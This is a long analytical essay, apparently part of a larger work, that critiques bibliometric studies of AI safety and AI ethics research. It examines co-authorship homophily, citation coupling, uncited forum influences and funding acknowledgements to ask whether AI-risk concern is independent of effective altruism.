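The calculation almost certainly used two groups, not three. The ratio 1 : 0.77 : 0.36 reproduces all three published percentages without counting the mixed authors. If their ties had counted as ties outside the group, the three figures could agree only if those ties made up less than 1% of the total, which is hard to believe when mixed authors are half the people in the network. The same arithmetic also reproduces, to within a tenth of a percentage point, the figures that Roytburg and Miller give after removing 100, 200, 300 and 400 of the best-connected authors.

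They probably counted only purely safety and purely ethics authors, because they describe the ties as joining authors "exclusively focused" on one subject or the other. If so, "over 80% of collaborations" excludes every collaboration that involves the mixed majority.

But this reading is hard to reconcile with their labelling rule. Under that rule, a purely safety author has no paper that matches an ethics keyword, and vice versa. A paper they wrote together would therefore match neither set of keywords, but every paper in the corpus matches at least one. Strictly pure authors would have no cross ties, and homophily would be 100%. The labels behind the 83.1% must have been looser than the published rule, perhaps because Roytburg and Miller assigned each mixed author to the side they leaned towards. In that case, many of the authors they call exclusively focused work on both subjects. The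 conference version, published in July 2026 with the same figures, links to the code and data, so someone could check how authors were labelled.

Chance is easier to estimate. If 1,233 safety authors and 1,003 ethics authors chose partners at random, about 50% of ties would fall within a group. The inferred tie counts give nearly the same baseline, 51%, whoever the authors were. Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*, defines an assortativity coefficient that takes the baseline into account:

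r = (observed share − chance share) / (1 − chance share).

The assortativity coefficient is 0 for random mixing and 1 when every tie stays within a group. The inferred counts give (0.831 − 0.506) / (1 − 0.506), or about 0.66. Newman found 0.62 for the race of sexual partners in a San Francisco survey and 0.59 for American college football teams playing within their own conference. Compared with these values, the separation between safety and ethics authors is strong.

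Part of the match between co-authors' labels, however, arises because an author's label depends on the same papers that create the author's ties. Suppose researchers chose their co-authors by lottery and tossed a coin to decide whether each paper would be about safety or ethics. Two people write one paper together and two more each with other people, and each is labelled by the topic of most of their three papers. If the shared paper is about safety, each has a 75% chance of being labelled a safety author. The chance that their labels match is 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%, although nobody prefers one field to the other. Shuffling the labels gives a baseline of 50%, so it would not detect the problem. A fairer test would label the two authors by their other papers only, or shuffle the papers' topics and then recompute the authors' labels.

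Papers with many authors are also a problem because, as Laber and Klein explain, the division into ties within a group and ties between groups stops working when more than two people interact at once. A paper by three safety researchers and two ethics researchers is a joint project of the two fields, but a pairwise network records it as four ties within the groups and six between them.

Roytburg and Miller read the 83.1% as evidence of "a powerful in-group preference". Laber and Klein warn that a key difficulty in this kind of research is separating preference from other causes, such as group sizes. Researchers often write with colleagues in their own laboratory and hire students to work on their own subject. Both habits would produce homophily by topic even if no one avoided the other field.

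Roytburg and Miller also built a network of papers, with ties between papers that shared an author. Overall homophily was lower in this network, at 71.2%, and only 46.5% of the ties involving a safety paper connected it to another safety paper. The same back-calculation gives an assortativity of about 0.40. The difference is consistent with some people writing about safety in one paper and ethics in another, and the many mixed authors suggest that this is common.

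### Bridges and distances compared with chance

According to Roytburg and Miller, the connection between the fields depends on a few brokers and is extremely fragile. The top 1% of authors by number of ties, a few dozen people, carry 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors. Their own null models make this less striking:

| Share of cross-group shortest paths | Observed | Labels shuffled | Ties rewired |
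|---|---|---|---|
| Through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Through the top 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Through the top 1%, after removing 100 authors | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Through the top 5%, after removing 100 authors | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| Through the top 5%, after removing 200 authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

When the "safety" and "ethics" labels are randomly shuffled, the top 1% still carry 52.9% of the paths between the two groups. Most of the concentration is therefore a general feature of this co-authorship network, in which a few prolific people connect everyone else. Only about five percentage points are related to the fields, a small but statistically significant difference.

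The gap from the rewired network is wider, about 20 points. Chodrow's objection applies here, because rewiring breaks up the tight clusters that papers with several authors create. In the real network, as would be true in many sciences, paths between clusters have to pass through the few people who belong to more than one.

Roytburg and Miller emphasise that deleting the 100 best-connected authors reduces the share of paths through the top 1% to zero. The share also falls to zero in both null models, probably because the deletions removed everyone in the original top 1%. They also write that connectivity decays far faster in the real network than in the null models, but their figures for the top 5% show the opposite. After 200 removals, the share of paths through the top 5% has dropped by 37 points in the real network, 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with rewired ties.

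The distances between authors tell a similar story. After five hops, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with an expected 21.5% when the labels are random. This looks like a barrier between the fields until one separates the two kinds of pairs within a group:

| Hops | Safety–safety | Ethics–ethics | Safety–ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
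| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At both five and seven hops, two ethics authors are less likely to be connected than an ethics author and a safety author are. At seven hops, the difference between cross-group pairs and the average for within-group pairs is no longer statistically significant. The figures suggest that safety authors are more densely connected than ethics authors at least as strongly as they suggest a gap between the two groups.

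The 21.5% baseline may also be too high. Averaging the three five-hop figures, weighted by the sizes of the two pure groups, gives about 18.6%, which is roughly what a shuffle restricted to those authors would have produced. The extra three points probably arose because the shuffle also gave safety and ethics labels to mixed authors, who tend to have more papers and therefore more ties. Against the lower baseline, the shortfall in cross-group connections would be less than two percentage points instead of nearly five.

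There is solid evidence that safety and ethics authors write with others in their own field more often than chance predicts, though how much more is uncertain. The evidence that the links between the two fields depend on a handful of authors is much weaker.

### One connected network of 200 papers

The Columbia students instead hand-picked 200 AI safety papers published from 2015 to 2025 to represent what people in the field regard as its canon. They began with landmark papers, added others by following social media, web forums and the publications of prominent researchers, and checked the result against four expert reading lists. The papers had 1,815 authors at 363 institutions.

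The students gave each pair of authors on an n-author paper a tie of strength 1/√(n − 1), to stop papers with long author lists from dominating the network. The strength is 1 for a two-author paper and one third for a ten-author paper.

Over 95% of the authors belonged to a single component, meaning that chains of co-authors connect them all. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Scientific Collaboration Networks* (2011) describes how such a "giant component" forms in most research fields once there are enough ties. *Who is the best connected scientist?* reports that the giant component held about 80% to 90% of authors in most of the scientific databases it examined, and fewer in high-energy theory and computer science. The Columbia figure is higher, but the students did not compare it with a null model. The papers they studied had at least nine authors on average, which makes it easier for a giant component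 to form.

The students also measured betweenness centrality, which counts how often a person lies on the shortest paths between other people. Authors who had given different affiliations on different papers made up less than 10% of the network but more than 60% of those above the 75th percentile for betweenness. Most had moved between universities and companies in mid-career. The students concluded from this that a small group of such people keeps the field connected.

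Some of this result follows automatically from how many papers each author has written. A one-paper author's coauthors are all on the same paper, so they are already connected to one another. The one-paper author therefore never lies on a shortest path between two other people and has a betweenness of zero. Such authors have also had little opportunity to report a second affiliation. Because high betweenness and multiple affiliations both require several papers, they would tend to occur together even if changing employers did nothing to connect people. To separate the effect of changing employers from that of writing more papers, the students would have to compare authors with equal numbers of papers.

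The students built a second network, of institutions, and it too had one large component, containing 95.6% of them. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind had produced the most papers, but elite universities ranked highest for eigenvector centrality, a measure that rewards ties to other well-connected institutions. The students inferred that the companies' research is relatively insular. The network's assortativity, apparently by type of institution, was 0.087. If random mixing put half the ties within a type, this value would mean that about 54% of ties were within a type. Universities, companies and non-profits therefore seem to mix almost freely. The students compared the field to a trading zone where different kinds of institution exchange knowledge, money and computing power.

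An average near zero can hide a lot of variation. *Multiscale mixing patterns in networks* (2017) illustrates this with five networks, each with 40 points and 160 ties. All five have an assortativity of exactly zero, but the mixing around individual points differs greatly between them. The students describe dense clusters of similar institutions with bridges between them, which suggests that 0.087 also hides variation.

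The students published their draft results and asked readers whether the corpus was right. One reader thought 200 papers were far too few, noting that a single fellowship programme had contributed to about 185. This reader also suspected that universities looked central because fellowship programmes borrow mentors from other institutions. The students agreed that this was possible and added that fellows might list their graduate programmes as their affiliation. Another reader objected that the corpus reflected what a few communities and experts treat as canonical, and pointed out that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* alone has around 5,000 citations. The students replied that every hand-picked sample reflects somebody's opinion and that selecting papers by keyword would introduce other distortions. They planned to repeat the analysis on a larger corpus and add a comparison field, possibly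 AI capabilities research.

The comparison would help show whether any feature of the network is specific to safety. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a conference abstract from August 2026, appears to describe a later version of the project. It reports that people with "hybrid credentials" connect academic and commercial institutions, but gives no new network figures. The sociologist Gil Eyal presented related work with Anna Thieser in March 2025, according to Stanford PACS's *Technology, Culture, and Power Speaker Series* (2025), but that talk was about job advertisements.

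### Why the two pictures differ

The results are compatible because they concern different questions. Roytburg and Miller asked how often people who write about safety collaborate with people who write about ethics. The Columbia students mostly left ethics out and asked how the authors and institutions behind safety papers are connected. Most of their network would fall on the safety side of Roytburg and Miller's divide.

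The component and homophily statistics also measure different things. Suppose there are two groups of 50 people, everyone has written with everyone else in their own group, and only one pair has written together across the groups. All 100 people are in a single component, but 2,450 of the 2,451 ties are within a group. A reader who saw only the component would think the field was unified, while one who saw only the homophily would think it was split.

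The results also depend on which authors are included. Roytburg and Miller removed the 78% of authors who had only one paper. The Columbia students kept them, and these one-paper authors must make up most of the Columbia network, because otherwise so few authors with several affiliations could not fill 60% of the top places for betweenness. A person who appears once, on a paper with 50 colleagues from a large company, adds 50 ties to the Columbia network and none to Roytburg and Miller's.

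Neither analysis shows how close a researcher is to effective altruism. Suppose half of the safety authors belonged to the movement, the other half had nothing to do with it, and no one had ever written a paper with someone from the other half. Roytburg and Miller could still have found a homophily of 83.1%, because both halves would be labeled as safety. The Columbia network would have split into two components, but a single joint paper would have merged them. High homophily between safety and ethics is therefore compatible with one community of concerned researchers, with several, or with a field in which most people are not especially concerned.

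Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the topics of the same two fields but chose not to draw conclusions about the links between the fields' communities. They wrote that this question calls for anthropological or sociological research.

### What a study of concerned researchers would need

A co-authorship study that addressed the dispute directly would start with a list of people instead of papers. One possible list is the signatories of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Other open letters are less suitable. Researchers interviewed 37 signatories of the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development and reported in *Communications of the ACM* that many neither expected nor advocated a pause. The researchers also thought it unlikely that every signatory unreservedly feared an existential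 risk. Even the extinction statement would miss people who share the concern but never saw the text or dislike signing things, so a careful study would also draw on public interviews and essays.

The study would then need each person's complete list of publications, because a search for papers on AI risk would miss the decades of work on neural networks or computer vision through which many senior researchers met their collaborators. It would also need a predetermined rule for who counts as part of effective altruism. A graded scale would probably work better than a yes or no, since attending one conference is a much weaker connection than running one of the movement's organisations. The labels should come from records other than the papers, so that they do not create the homophily the study is trying to measure.

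The most important addition would be a comparison group. Machine learning papers often have many authors, and prolific researchers can be within two coauthorship steps of thousands of people. Suppose that 40% of the concerned researchers outside the movement have written with someone who has written with a member. If 38% of unconcerned researchers with similar careers have the same connection, the 40% figure is almost no evidence that concern is linked to closeness to the movement. If only 10% do, concerned researchers are closer to the movement than their peers, and the reason is worth investigating. The two groups should match in subfield, seniority, country and number of papers. The null model should keep papers whole, as Chodrow recommends, and shuffle labels only among people with similar careers.

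Finally, the date of a collaboration matters, because a joint paper from 2024 cannot explain an opinion that somebody expressed in 2015. Roytburg and Miller's data begin in 2020, six years after *Superintelligence* appeared and five years after the first large grants, so their network omits many of the collaborations that could have shaped early views about AI risk. A study of independence would have to cut off each person's network when that person first expressed concern, and measure the distance to the movement as it stood then.

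## Who cites whom

Reference lists can reveal shared influences that a co-authorship network misses, such as when two researchers who have never met learned the same argument from the same book. In citation studies of the literature around AI risk, Jehn and colleagues found that academic work on AI risk shares many references with the founding texts on existential risk, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that most papers in AI safety and AI ethics never refer to the other field. Both results are weak evidence about independence, because authors often cite works that did not persuade them and leave out works that did.

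### Three ways to measure citation

Direct citation links a paper to another in its reference list. Co-citation links two works when a later paper cites both. Bibliographic coupling links two papers that cite the same work.

Among the five invented papers used earlier, Papers 1, 2 and 5 all cite K and L, Papers 2 and 3 cite N, and Papers 3 and 4 cite R. Paper 1 has a direct citation tie to K. K and L have a co-citation strength of three, because three papers cite both. Papers 1 and 2 have a coupling strength of two, because they share two references.

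Direct citation and coupling are more useful than co-citation for measuring independence because they are based on the sources an author cited, whereas co-citation depends on what later authors cite together. Two papers can be co-cited even if the people who wrote them have never heard of each other. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), for example, discusses the concerns of "people like Hinton and Bostrom". Papers that cite both men would give them a strong co-citation tie, but this would only show that other people group them together.

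### How the usual method discounts famous works

Full counting, the simplest way to measure coupling, adds one for every shared reference. Perianes-Rodriguez, Waltman and van Eck (2016), in *Constructing bibliometric networks*, proposed an alternative called fractional counting. If n papers in the corpus cite a work, that work adds 1/(n − 1) to the link between each pair of them. Each paper is linked to the n − 1 others, so its citation of the work has a total weight of one.

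In the example, three papers cite K, so K adds 1/2 to each link. Only two papers cite N, so N adds 1.

| Papers | Shared works | Full counting | Fractional counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | K, L | 2 | 1 |
| 1 and 5 | K, L | 2 | 1 |
| 2 and 5 | K, L | 2 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | N | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | R | 1 | 1 |

Papers 1, 2 and 5 form a tight group under full counting, but the group disappears under fractional counting because all five links are then equally strong.

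The more papers cite a shared reference, the less it adds to each link. A work cited by 100 papers adds 1/99, or about 0.01, while a work cited by two papers adds 1. Jehn and colleagues, who used this method, describe it slightly differently, as dividing by the total number of citations, which would give 0.01 and 0.5. Under either description, the work cited by two papers counts at least 50 times as much as the one cited by 100.

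Fractional counting, which gives heavily cited works less weight, makes sense for mapping topics. Perianes-Rodriguez and colleagues give the example of a paper that cites both a little-known article on a closely related problem and a famous review of the whole literature. The little-known article is a better guide to the paper's subject, but full counting would give the review far more influence over the map.

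A study of independence should give more weight to widely cited works, but fractional counting gives them less. If 100 authors took their main argument from *Superintelligence*, the book would be a common cause of their opinions, and they might all have inherited the same mistake. Fractional counting would add only 0.01 to the link between any two of them. Two authors who both cited an obscure report on sensor noise would appear much more closely linked.

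Full counting can also let a few extreme cases dominate the result. Perianes-Rodriguez and colleagues studied co-authorship between 750 universities in 2014. Just 0.05% of the publications had authors from more than 20 of the universities, but they produced 62% of all the links. Nearly all the universities merged into one large group under full counting, but separated largely by country under fractional counting. A book that 500 papers cite would create 124,750 links by itself. A study of independence would do best to report both counts and name the works that most of the authors cite.

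### The literature that uses Bostrom's terms

Jehn and colleagues searched OpenAlex in July 2024 for "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk" in a document's title, abstract or, where available, full text. Software grouped the 3,437 results by bibliographic coupling, and the team voted on which clusters were relevant, leaving 1,105 documents in ten clusters. One cluster covers artificial intelligence and another, "Foundations", holds the field's founding texts. Others cover climate change, pandemics and food security, among other subjects. The literature grew from around 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, and in most years about a quarter of the publications focused on AI.

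The Foundations cluster overlapped most with the AI and climate change clusters. Jehn and colleagues think it overlapped with the AI cluster because many early scholars of existential risk were particularly interested in AI and discussed it in their founding works. Their explanation fits the view that academic concern about AI has a single origin.

However, AI and climate change are also the two subjects with the most papers, and the overlap between two clusters is a sum over all their pairs of papers. If every pair were equally similar, a cluster of 200 papers would overlap with Foundations four times as much as a cluster of 50. A null model could separate the effect of size from real similarity. *Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling* (2026) uses one for direct citations, shuffling the subfield labels among articles published in the same year. Jehn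 and colleagues report no such baseline for their overlaps, so it is unclear how much closer AI is to the founding texts than its size would predict.

Jehn and colleagues also found that a small set of authors wrote many of the papers. Seth Baum and David Denkenberger had published the most. Many of the other prolific authors worked at a few institutions, including the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and the Oxford and Cambridge centres described earlier. Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom contributed around 60% of publications. A small group wrote most of the documents in the Foundations and food security clusters, but they report that this was not true of the other clusters, including AI. Their data therefore give little support to the claim that a few people write most of the academic literature on AI risk, though many different authors can still depend on the same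 few sources.

The search terms also favour work with shared intellectual origins. Bostrom, who coined "existential risk", also co-edited the 2008 book that made "global catastrophic risk" prominent. Someone who uses either phrase in its technical sense probably learned it from Bostrom or from someone who had read Bostrom. A computer scientist who independently concluded that machines might escape human control, but described the danger in other words, would not appear in the search results. Research on nuclear war shows how much the terms can miss, since it has considered the end of civilisation for decades but has no cluster of its own on the map. Jehn and colleagues suggest this is because the research is older than the formal study of existential risk and has its own community.

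Jehn and colleagues later removed another informative group by dropping documents with a total link strength below two. Under fractional counting, one shared reference adds one to this total, however many other papers cite it. A paper whose only shared reference was *Superintelligence* would therefore have been dropped. Its author might be the kind of outsider the dispute concerns, someone who met the argument in Bostrom's book and had no other connection to the field.

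About half of the documents had no connection to the main group, but some of these clearly came from people who knew the field well. One is by Jehn, the study's lead author, and another is Goertzel's 2015 critique of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's ideas about AI risk. Jehn and colleagues explain that most unconnected documents share few references with the rest, but that OpenAlex also has incorrect or missing reference lists, which can make an author look independent.

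The researchers who mapped the field also belong to it. All those who judged the clusters had experience or publications in it, and the acknowledgements thank Baum and Denkenberger, the two most prolific authors, for comments on drafts. Open Philanthropy funded the work. Expertise helps in judging a document's relevance, but it also means that insiders set the field's boundaries. They still describe the field as partially isolated from other research communities and criticise its neglect of nuclear war and its shortage of women.

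The AI cluster includes papers that criticise the arguments for existential risk, such as one by Müller and Cannon (2022), alongside work on near-term harms and the moral status of digital minds. These authors cite much of the same literature as the people they disagree with, so a place in the cluster does not imply concern about AI.

### References between safety and ethics

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied whether AI ethics and AI safety papers mention the other field, instead of whether they share references. The latest version of their study covers 3,555 papers, split almost evenly between the two fields. They used a language model, GPT-6 Luna, to check the full text of each paper for any reference to the other field or its literature. The model found none in 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers.

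The model also scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement measures how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions or the tensions between the two fields. Integration measures how far it brings their concerns together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh class a paper as "disengaged" if both scores are below 3, which was true of 95.4% of papers. Of the remaining 163, 72 set the two fields' concerns side by side without much discussion of their differences, 59 tried to connect them, and 32 rejected the other field's framing.

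Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores can't show whether a refusal was deliberate. A paper on noisy training data is labeled "disengaged" even if its author had no reason to discuss ethics. An ethics paper that studies alignment methods without discussing safety as a field gets the same label, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh instructed the model not to count shared topics as engagement. The label also covers papers that mention the other field only in passing, which make up 21% of all ethics papers and 34% of all safety papers.

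To check the scores, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh read 272 papers, 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rarer categories and 100 chosen at random from the disengaged ones. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it and changed their scores if the reasons convinced them. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62.

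The lower figures better show how closely the model matches an independent reader, because the higher ones come from people who had seen the model's arguments. Small errors also matter because the disengaged category is so large. If 2 of the 100 disengaged papers had belonged elsewhere, the same error rate across the whole category would mean about 67 misplaced papers, while the other three categories contain 163 papers combined. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report no separate human check of the yes-or-no answers behind the 75% and 60%.

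Even if those percentages are accurate, they need a baseline. A paper on facial recognition and one on agents that tamper with their own reward signals have little reason to cite each other. Cunningham and Greene (2024) estimated a baseline for papers on explainable AI in *Knowledge Transfer, Knowledge Gaps, and Knowledge Silos in Citation Networks*. They grouped the papers into research areas and divided the number of citations between each two areas by the number of possible pairs of papers. They then compared this rate with the rate expected from how similar the two areas' subjects were and which other areas they cited. They identified a "knowledge gap" where the actual rate was much lower, and found several between related areas.

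Cunningham and Greene treat these gaps as failures to share knowledge. A gap could be valuable to someone assessing testimony, because agreement between two groups would count for more if they had not read each other. Interpretability would be a natural place to look for such agreement, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both fields work on it.

However, the study does not record who has ties to effective altruism, which limits its use in the dispute over concerned researchers. The co-authorship gap between safety and ethics has the same limitation.

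### What a citation shows

Papers cite *Superintelligence* for very different reasons. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) cites it to refute it, arguing that performance on specific tasks is a better basis for assessing AI risk than Bostrom's broad notion of superintelligence. The introduction to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* calls the book influential, and the paper then analyses three opposing arguments. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) cites it along with several of Bostrom's other works, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, and a forecast shared as an online document.

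Bibliographic coupling would link all three papers because they all cite *Superintelligence*. Almost anyone who writes about existential risk from AI, for or against, has a reason to cite that book, while far fewer people would know about the shared document. Only the third reference list has a combination of sources that suggests its writer is immersed in the same literature as the AI safety community.

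Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's figures suggest that most references between AI ethics and AI safety are made in passing. About 84% of ethics papers that mention safety, and 87% of safety papers that mention ethics, still count as disengaged. Few references are hostile, but the rate is higher in ethics, where 5.5% of papers that mention safety reject its framing, compared with 0.9% in the other direction. A network that counted every reference as a sign of closeness would therefore group some of a field's strongest critics with its associates.

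Citations also depend on what authors see. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, collected more than 8,000 machine learning papers that social media influencers had shared between 2018 and 2023. They matched these on nine characteristics with papers the influencers had not shared, and found that the shared papers received significantly more citations. Two authors may therefore cite the same paper because they follow the same account. This shared influence on what they read has little to do with how persuasive either found the paper.

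Citations of replications, in which a separate group tests the same claim, would give more direct evidence of independence. Counting them would measure whether researchers check each other's results, which a count of shared references does not.

### What a missing citation shows

A researcher can adopt an idea from a talk, a conversation or a web forum and never cite it. This is a particular problem in AI safety because much of the discussion has taken place outside journals. Critch and Krueger wrote in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) that much of the contemporary thinking on existential risk from AI was informally written, non-technical or not explicitly framed in those terms, and that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed the subject explicitly and at length.

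They also thought that the subject's association with science fiction, which media reports had reinforced, deterred some academics. An author who wanted colleagues to take a paper seriously might have had reason to leave out the blog posts and popular books that prompted it.

Other obstacles are more mundane. *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, complains that neither site makes it easy to cite its posts in academic papers. Even when authors cite them, catalogues such as OpenAlex may not record the link because they don't include the posts.

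Authors stop citing sources for ideas that everyone knows. Few biologists cite Darwin when they mention natural selection. Within AI safety, someone can write about an AI that pursues the wrong goal without naming a source, and readers will not expect one. The more familiar an idea is within a community, the less the community's citations may show about its origin.

The likelihood ratios introduced earlier show how much these problems weaken the evidence. Suppose that 60% of the authors persuaded by *Superintelligence* cite it, and that 20% of other authors on the subject cite it as background or to criticise it. Persuaded authors are then three times as likely as the others to cite the book, and the others are twice as likely to leave it out (80% against 40%). An observer who started at even odds that the book had influenced an author would move to 75% after seeing a citation and to 33%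 after finding none.

Now suppose the source is a forum post, which 5% of persuaded authors and 1% of others cite. A citation would be stronger evidence than before, with a ratio of five to one. But a missing citation would be very weak evidence, because 95% of persuaded authors and 99% of others would not cite the post. An observer who saw a 50% chance that an author had been persuaded would lower it only to 49%. These percentages are invented, and nobody appears to have measured the real ones. The strength of a missing citation as evidence depends on how often people in a field cite what influenced them, and that rate is probably low for informal sources.

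### Rediscovery without citation

Sometimes two people publish the same idea and neither cites the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that this can happen when safety and ethics researchers work separately, with one field "rediscovering" concepts that the other already has. They regard this as wasted effort and do not estimate how common it is. But people who treat agreement among researchers as independent evidence hope to find genuine rediscoveries, which are hard to distinguish from borrowing that the author forgot or chose not to mention.

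Dates can sometimes rule out influence. Wiener's 1960 warning cannot have come from Bostrom. Publication dates are less useful for more recent authors because an idea may circulate for years before it reaches a journal. A historian would look for the earliest dated trace of the idea, such as lecture notes, a recorded talk or an email, and then ask what the author could have read or heard by then.

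The details of an argument can also reveal its source. Scholars who compare manuscripts look for shared copying mistakes, because two scribes are unlikely to make the same odd mistake separately. Shared arbitrary choices in an argument are similar evidence of a common source. Two people might independently conclude that an AI with a badly chosen goal would be dangerous, but if both illustrate the point with paperclips, one of them has almost certainly come across Bostrom's example, directly or second-hand. Someone who reached the same conclusion from a problem in control engineering, using that field's terms and examples, has a better claim to independent discovery.

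General similarity of wording is weaker evidence of influence. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the language of safety and ethics papers had grown more alike over time, but they point out that generative AI tools may be partly responsible, since these tools make scientific writing more uniform.

Two authors may also arrive at the same idea through a shared influence that neither would think to cite. Critch and Krueger note that science fiction popularised the idea of existential risk from AI before it became a subject of serious inquiry. Two engineers who saw the same films as teenagers could each sincerely believe that they had thought of the danger alone. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if each had tested the idea against their own technical knowledge than if the films had mainly made it feel familiar.

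Researchers can ask an author where an idea came from, but people do not always remember, and some have an interest in appearing original. The answer is more convincing if older documents support it, and more informative if it covers particular claims separately.

### Citations of the forums and of *Superintelligence*

*Researching Alignment Research* (Kirchner et al., 2022) is the closest thing to an overview of the informal literature, though it is now several years old. It covers AI alignment work from several kinds of source, including 707 papers on the preprint server arXiv and 2,138 posts on the Alignment Forum. Theoretical work appeared mostly on the forum. Posts are often much shorter than papers, so the two totals do not measure how much research appeared in each place, but they do show that a study limited to papers would have missed a large part of the discussion. According to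 *Unintentional AI Safety Research*, a LessWrong post, about half of the respondents to a separate 2022 survey called the Alignment Forum their primary platform for sharing research.

Kirchner and colleagues counted where work appeared but not who cited it. There does not seem to be a published study of how often academic papers cite LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, or of why they cite *Superintelligence*. The available evidence is anecdotal. On the EA Forum, effective altruism's main web forum, a commenter in the discussion *Google Scholar is now listing some EA Forum posts* said the posts were listed because academics, including the commenter, had cited such posts.

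Even careful reviews often exclude the forums. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), the earlier review that supplied the first part of Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's safety collection, covered only peer-reviewed research. It acknowledges that this left out preprints and the extensive discussions on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. The later study added preprints but may still not reflect the forum discussions.

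The missing study would not be hard to do. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found full texts for all but 19 of their papers, and a program could search those texts for the forums' web addresses and for Bostrom's book. Two people, working separately and without seeing a model's answers, could then sort each citation into support, criticism or background. The results would be most useful for authors' earliest papers on AI risk, because by the time a researcher has written ten, the reference list mostly reflects what people in the field are expected to cite.

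## Who is thanked for funding

Funding acknowledgements are the most direct public link between a researcher and a funder. Open Philanthropy provided more than 70% of the philanthropic money in one tally of AI safety's main funders for 2025, but only about 5% of the safety papers at three leading conferences acknowledge its support. The first figure is a share of money and the second a share of papers, and neither shows how much a researcher depends on the funder or whether the funding came before the researcher's opinion.

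### From a sentence of thanks to a database

An acknowledgement is ordinary prose, so software has to find the funders in it. *Characterization, description, and considerations for the use of funding acknowledgement data* (2016) shows how this works in Web of Science, a large commercial catalogue of papers. In the paper's example, an author thanks two referees, the National Natural Science Foundation of China, a Japanese fellowship scheme and two other programmes, and gives a grant number for each funder. The catalogue stores the full passage in one field, the funders' names in a second and the grant numbers in a third. The referees gave no money, so they belong only in the field with the full passage.

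Databases sometimes list the wrong funders. *Funding Covid-19 research* (2022) compared database records with the papers themselves and found cases in which an algorithm had apparently mistaken an author's employer for a funder. In 20 other cases, a database listed a private organisation that appeared in the paper's conflict-of-interest section but had not funded the research.

Identifying a paper's funder is harder than detecting that the paper was funded. Grassano, Rotolo and colleagues (2016), in *Funding Data from Publication Acknowledgements*, hand-coded the acknowledgements of 7,510 UK cancer papers and used the results to check two databases. Web of Science recorded funding for about 93% of the papers that thanked a funder, but listed the funders incorrectly in about 32% of cases. MEDLINE/PubMed, a medical database, found fewer than half of the funded papers and got the funders wrong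 in about 75% of cases.

The same funder can appear under dozens of names. In *Linking Global Science Funding to Research Publications*, Dalsgaard, Silva and Ai (2026) tried to standardise 7.4 million different funder names from Web of Science. Their software put the names in lower case, extracted acronyms and grouped names that were almost identical. It then compared each group with an index of known organisations, first for an exact match, then for one name contained in another, and then for a matching acronym. The team checked the most common unmatched names by hand. They also tried using language models to check the matches, but the models tended to merge different organisations or give wrong answers confidently.

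The 1.9 million matched names cover 72% of funder mentions in papers. Only 0.1% of names that appear at least 1,000 times were unmatched, compared with 73.5% of names that appear up to about ten times. A small charity is therefore much more likely than a national science agency to be missing from the data. Comparing spellings also cannot connect "Open Philanthropy" with its new name, "Coefficient Giving", so somebody has to add the new name to the index.

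Even perfect software would find only the funding that authors choose to report. Grassano and colleagues list three earlier studies of papers known to come from particular funding programmes, in which 53%, 73% and 75% of the papers reported funding. Customs also differ by subject. One study found that 94% of articles in the biology journal *Cell* thanked a funder, while another found 3% in the philosophy journal *Mind*. If a philosopher's paper on AI risk thanks no funder, that is therefore weak evidence that the work was unfunded.

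### The AI Safety Research Tracker

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* describes the AI Safety Research Tracker, which applies these methods to AI safety. The tracker covers all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences, from 2019 to 2026, except NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract as AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers (4.2%) as AI safety, and their share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

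The second stage used the full texts of roughly 2,300 of these safety papers. A program searched each paper's opening page and acknowledgements for names from a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then classified each match as an author's affiliation, an acknowledgement or just a mention. Without this check, a paper that only tested one of OpenAI's models could be counted as having a tie to OpenAI.

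About 600 papers had a verified link to at least one organisation or funder on the list. The commonest links included these:

| Link | Papers |
|---|---|
| Thanks Open Philanthropy | 120 |
| Has an author at Google DeepMind | 107 |
| Has an author at OpenAI | 74 |
| Has an author at Anthropic | 51 |
| Thanks the Long-Term Future Fund | 10 |
| Thanks the Future of Life Institute | 8 |

The Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism and makes small grants, mostly to individuals and new projects. Open Philanthropy leads it and every other philanthropic funder by more than a factor of ten.

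The share of safety papers with a link to a listed organisation or funder fell from 56% in 2019 (5 of 9) to 16% in 2026 (150 of 954). The number of linked papers grew 30-fold, but the number of unlinked papers grew about 200-fold, from 4 to 804.

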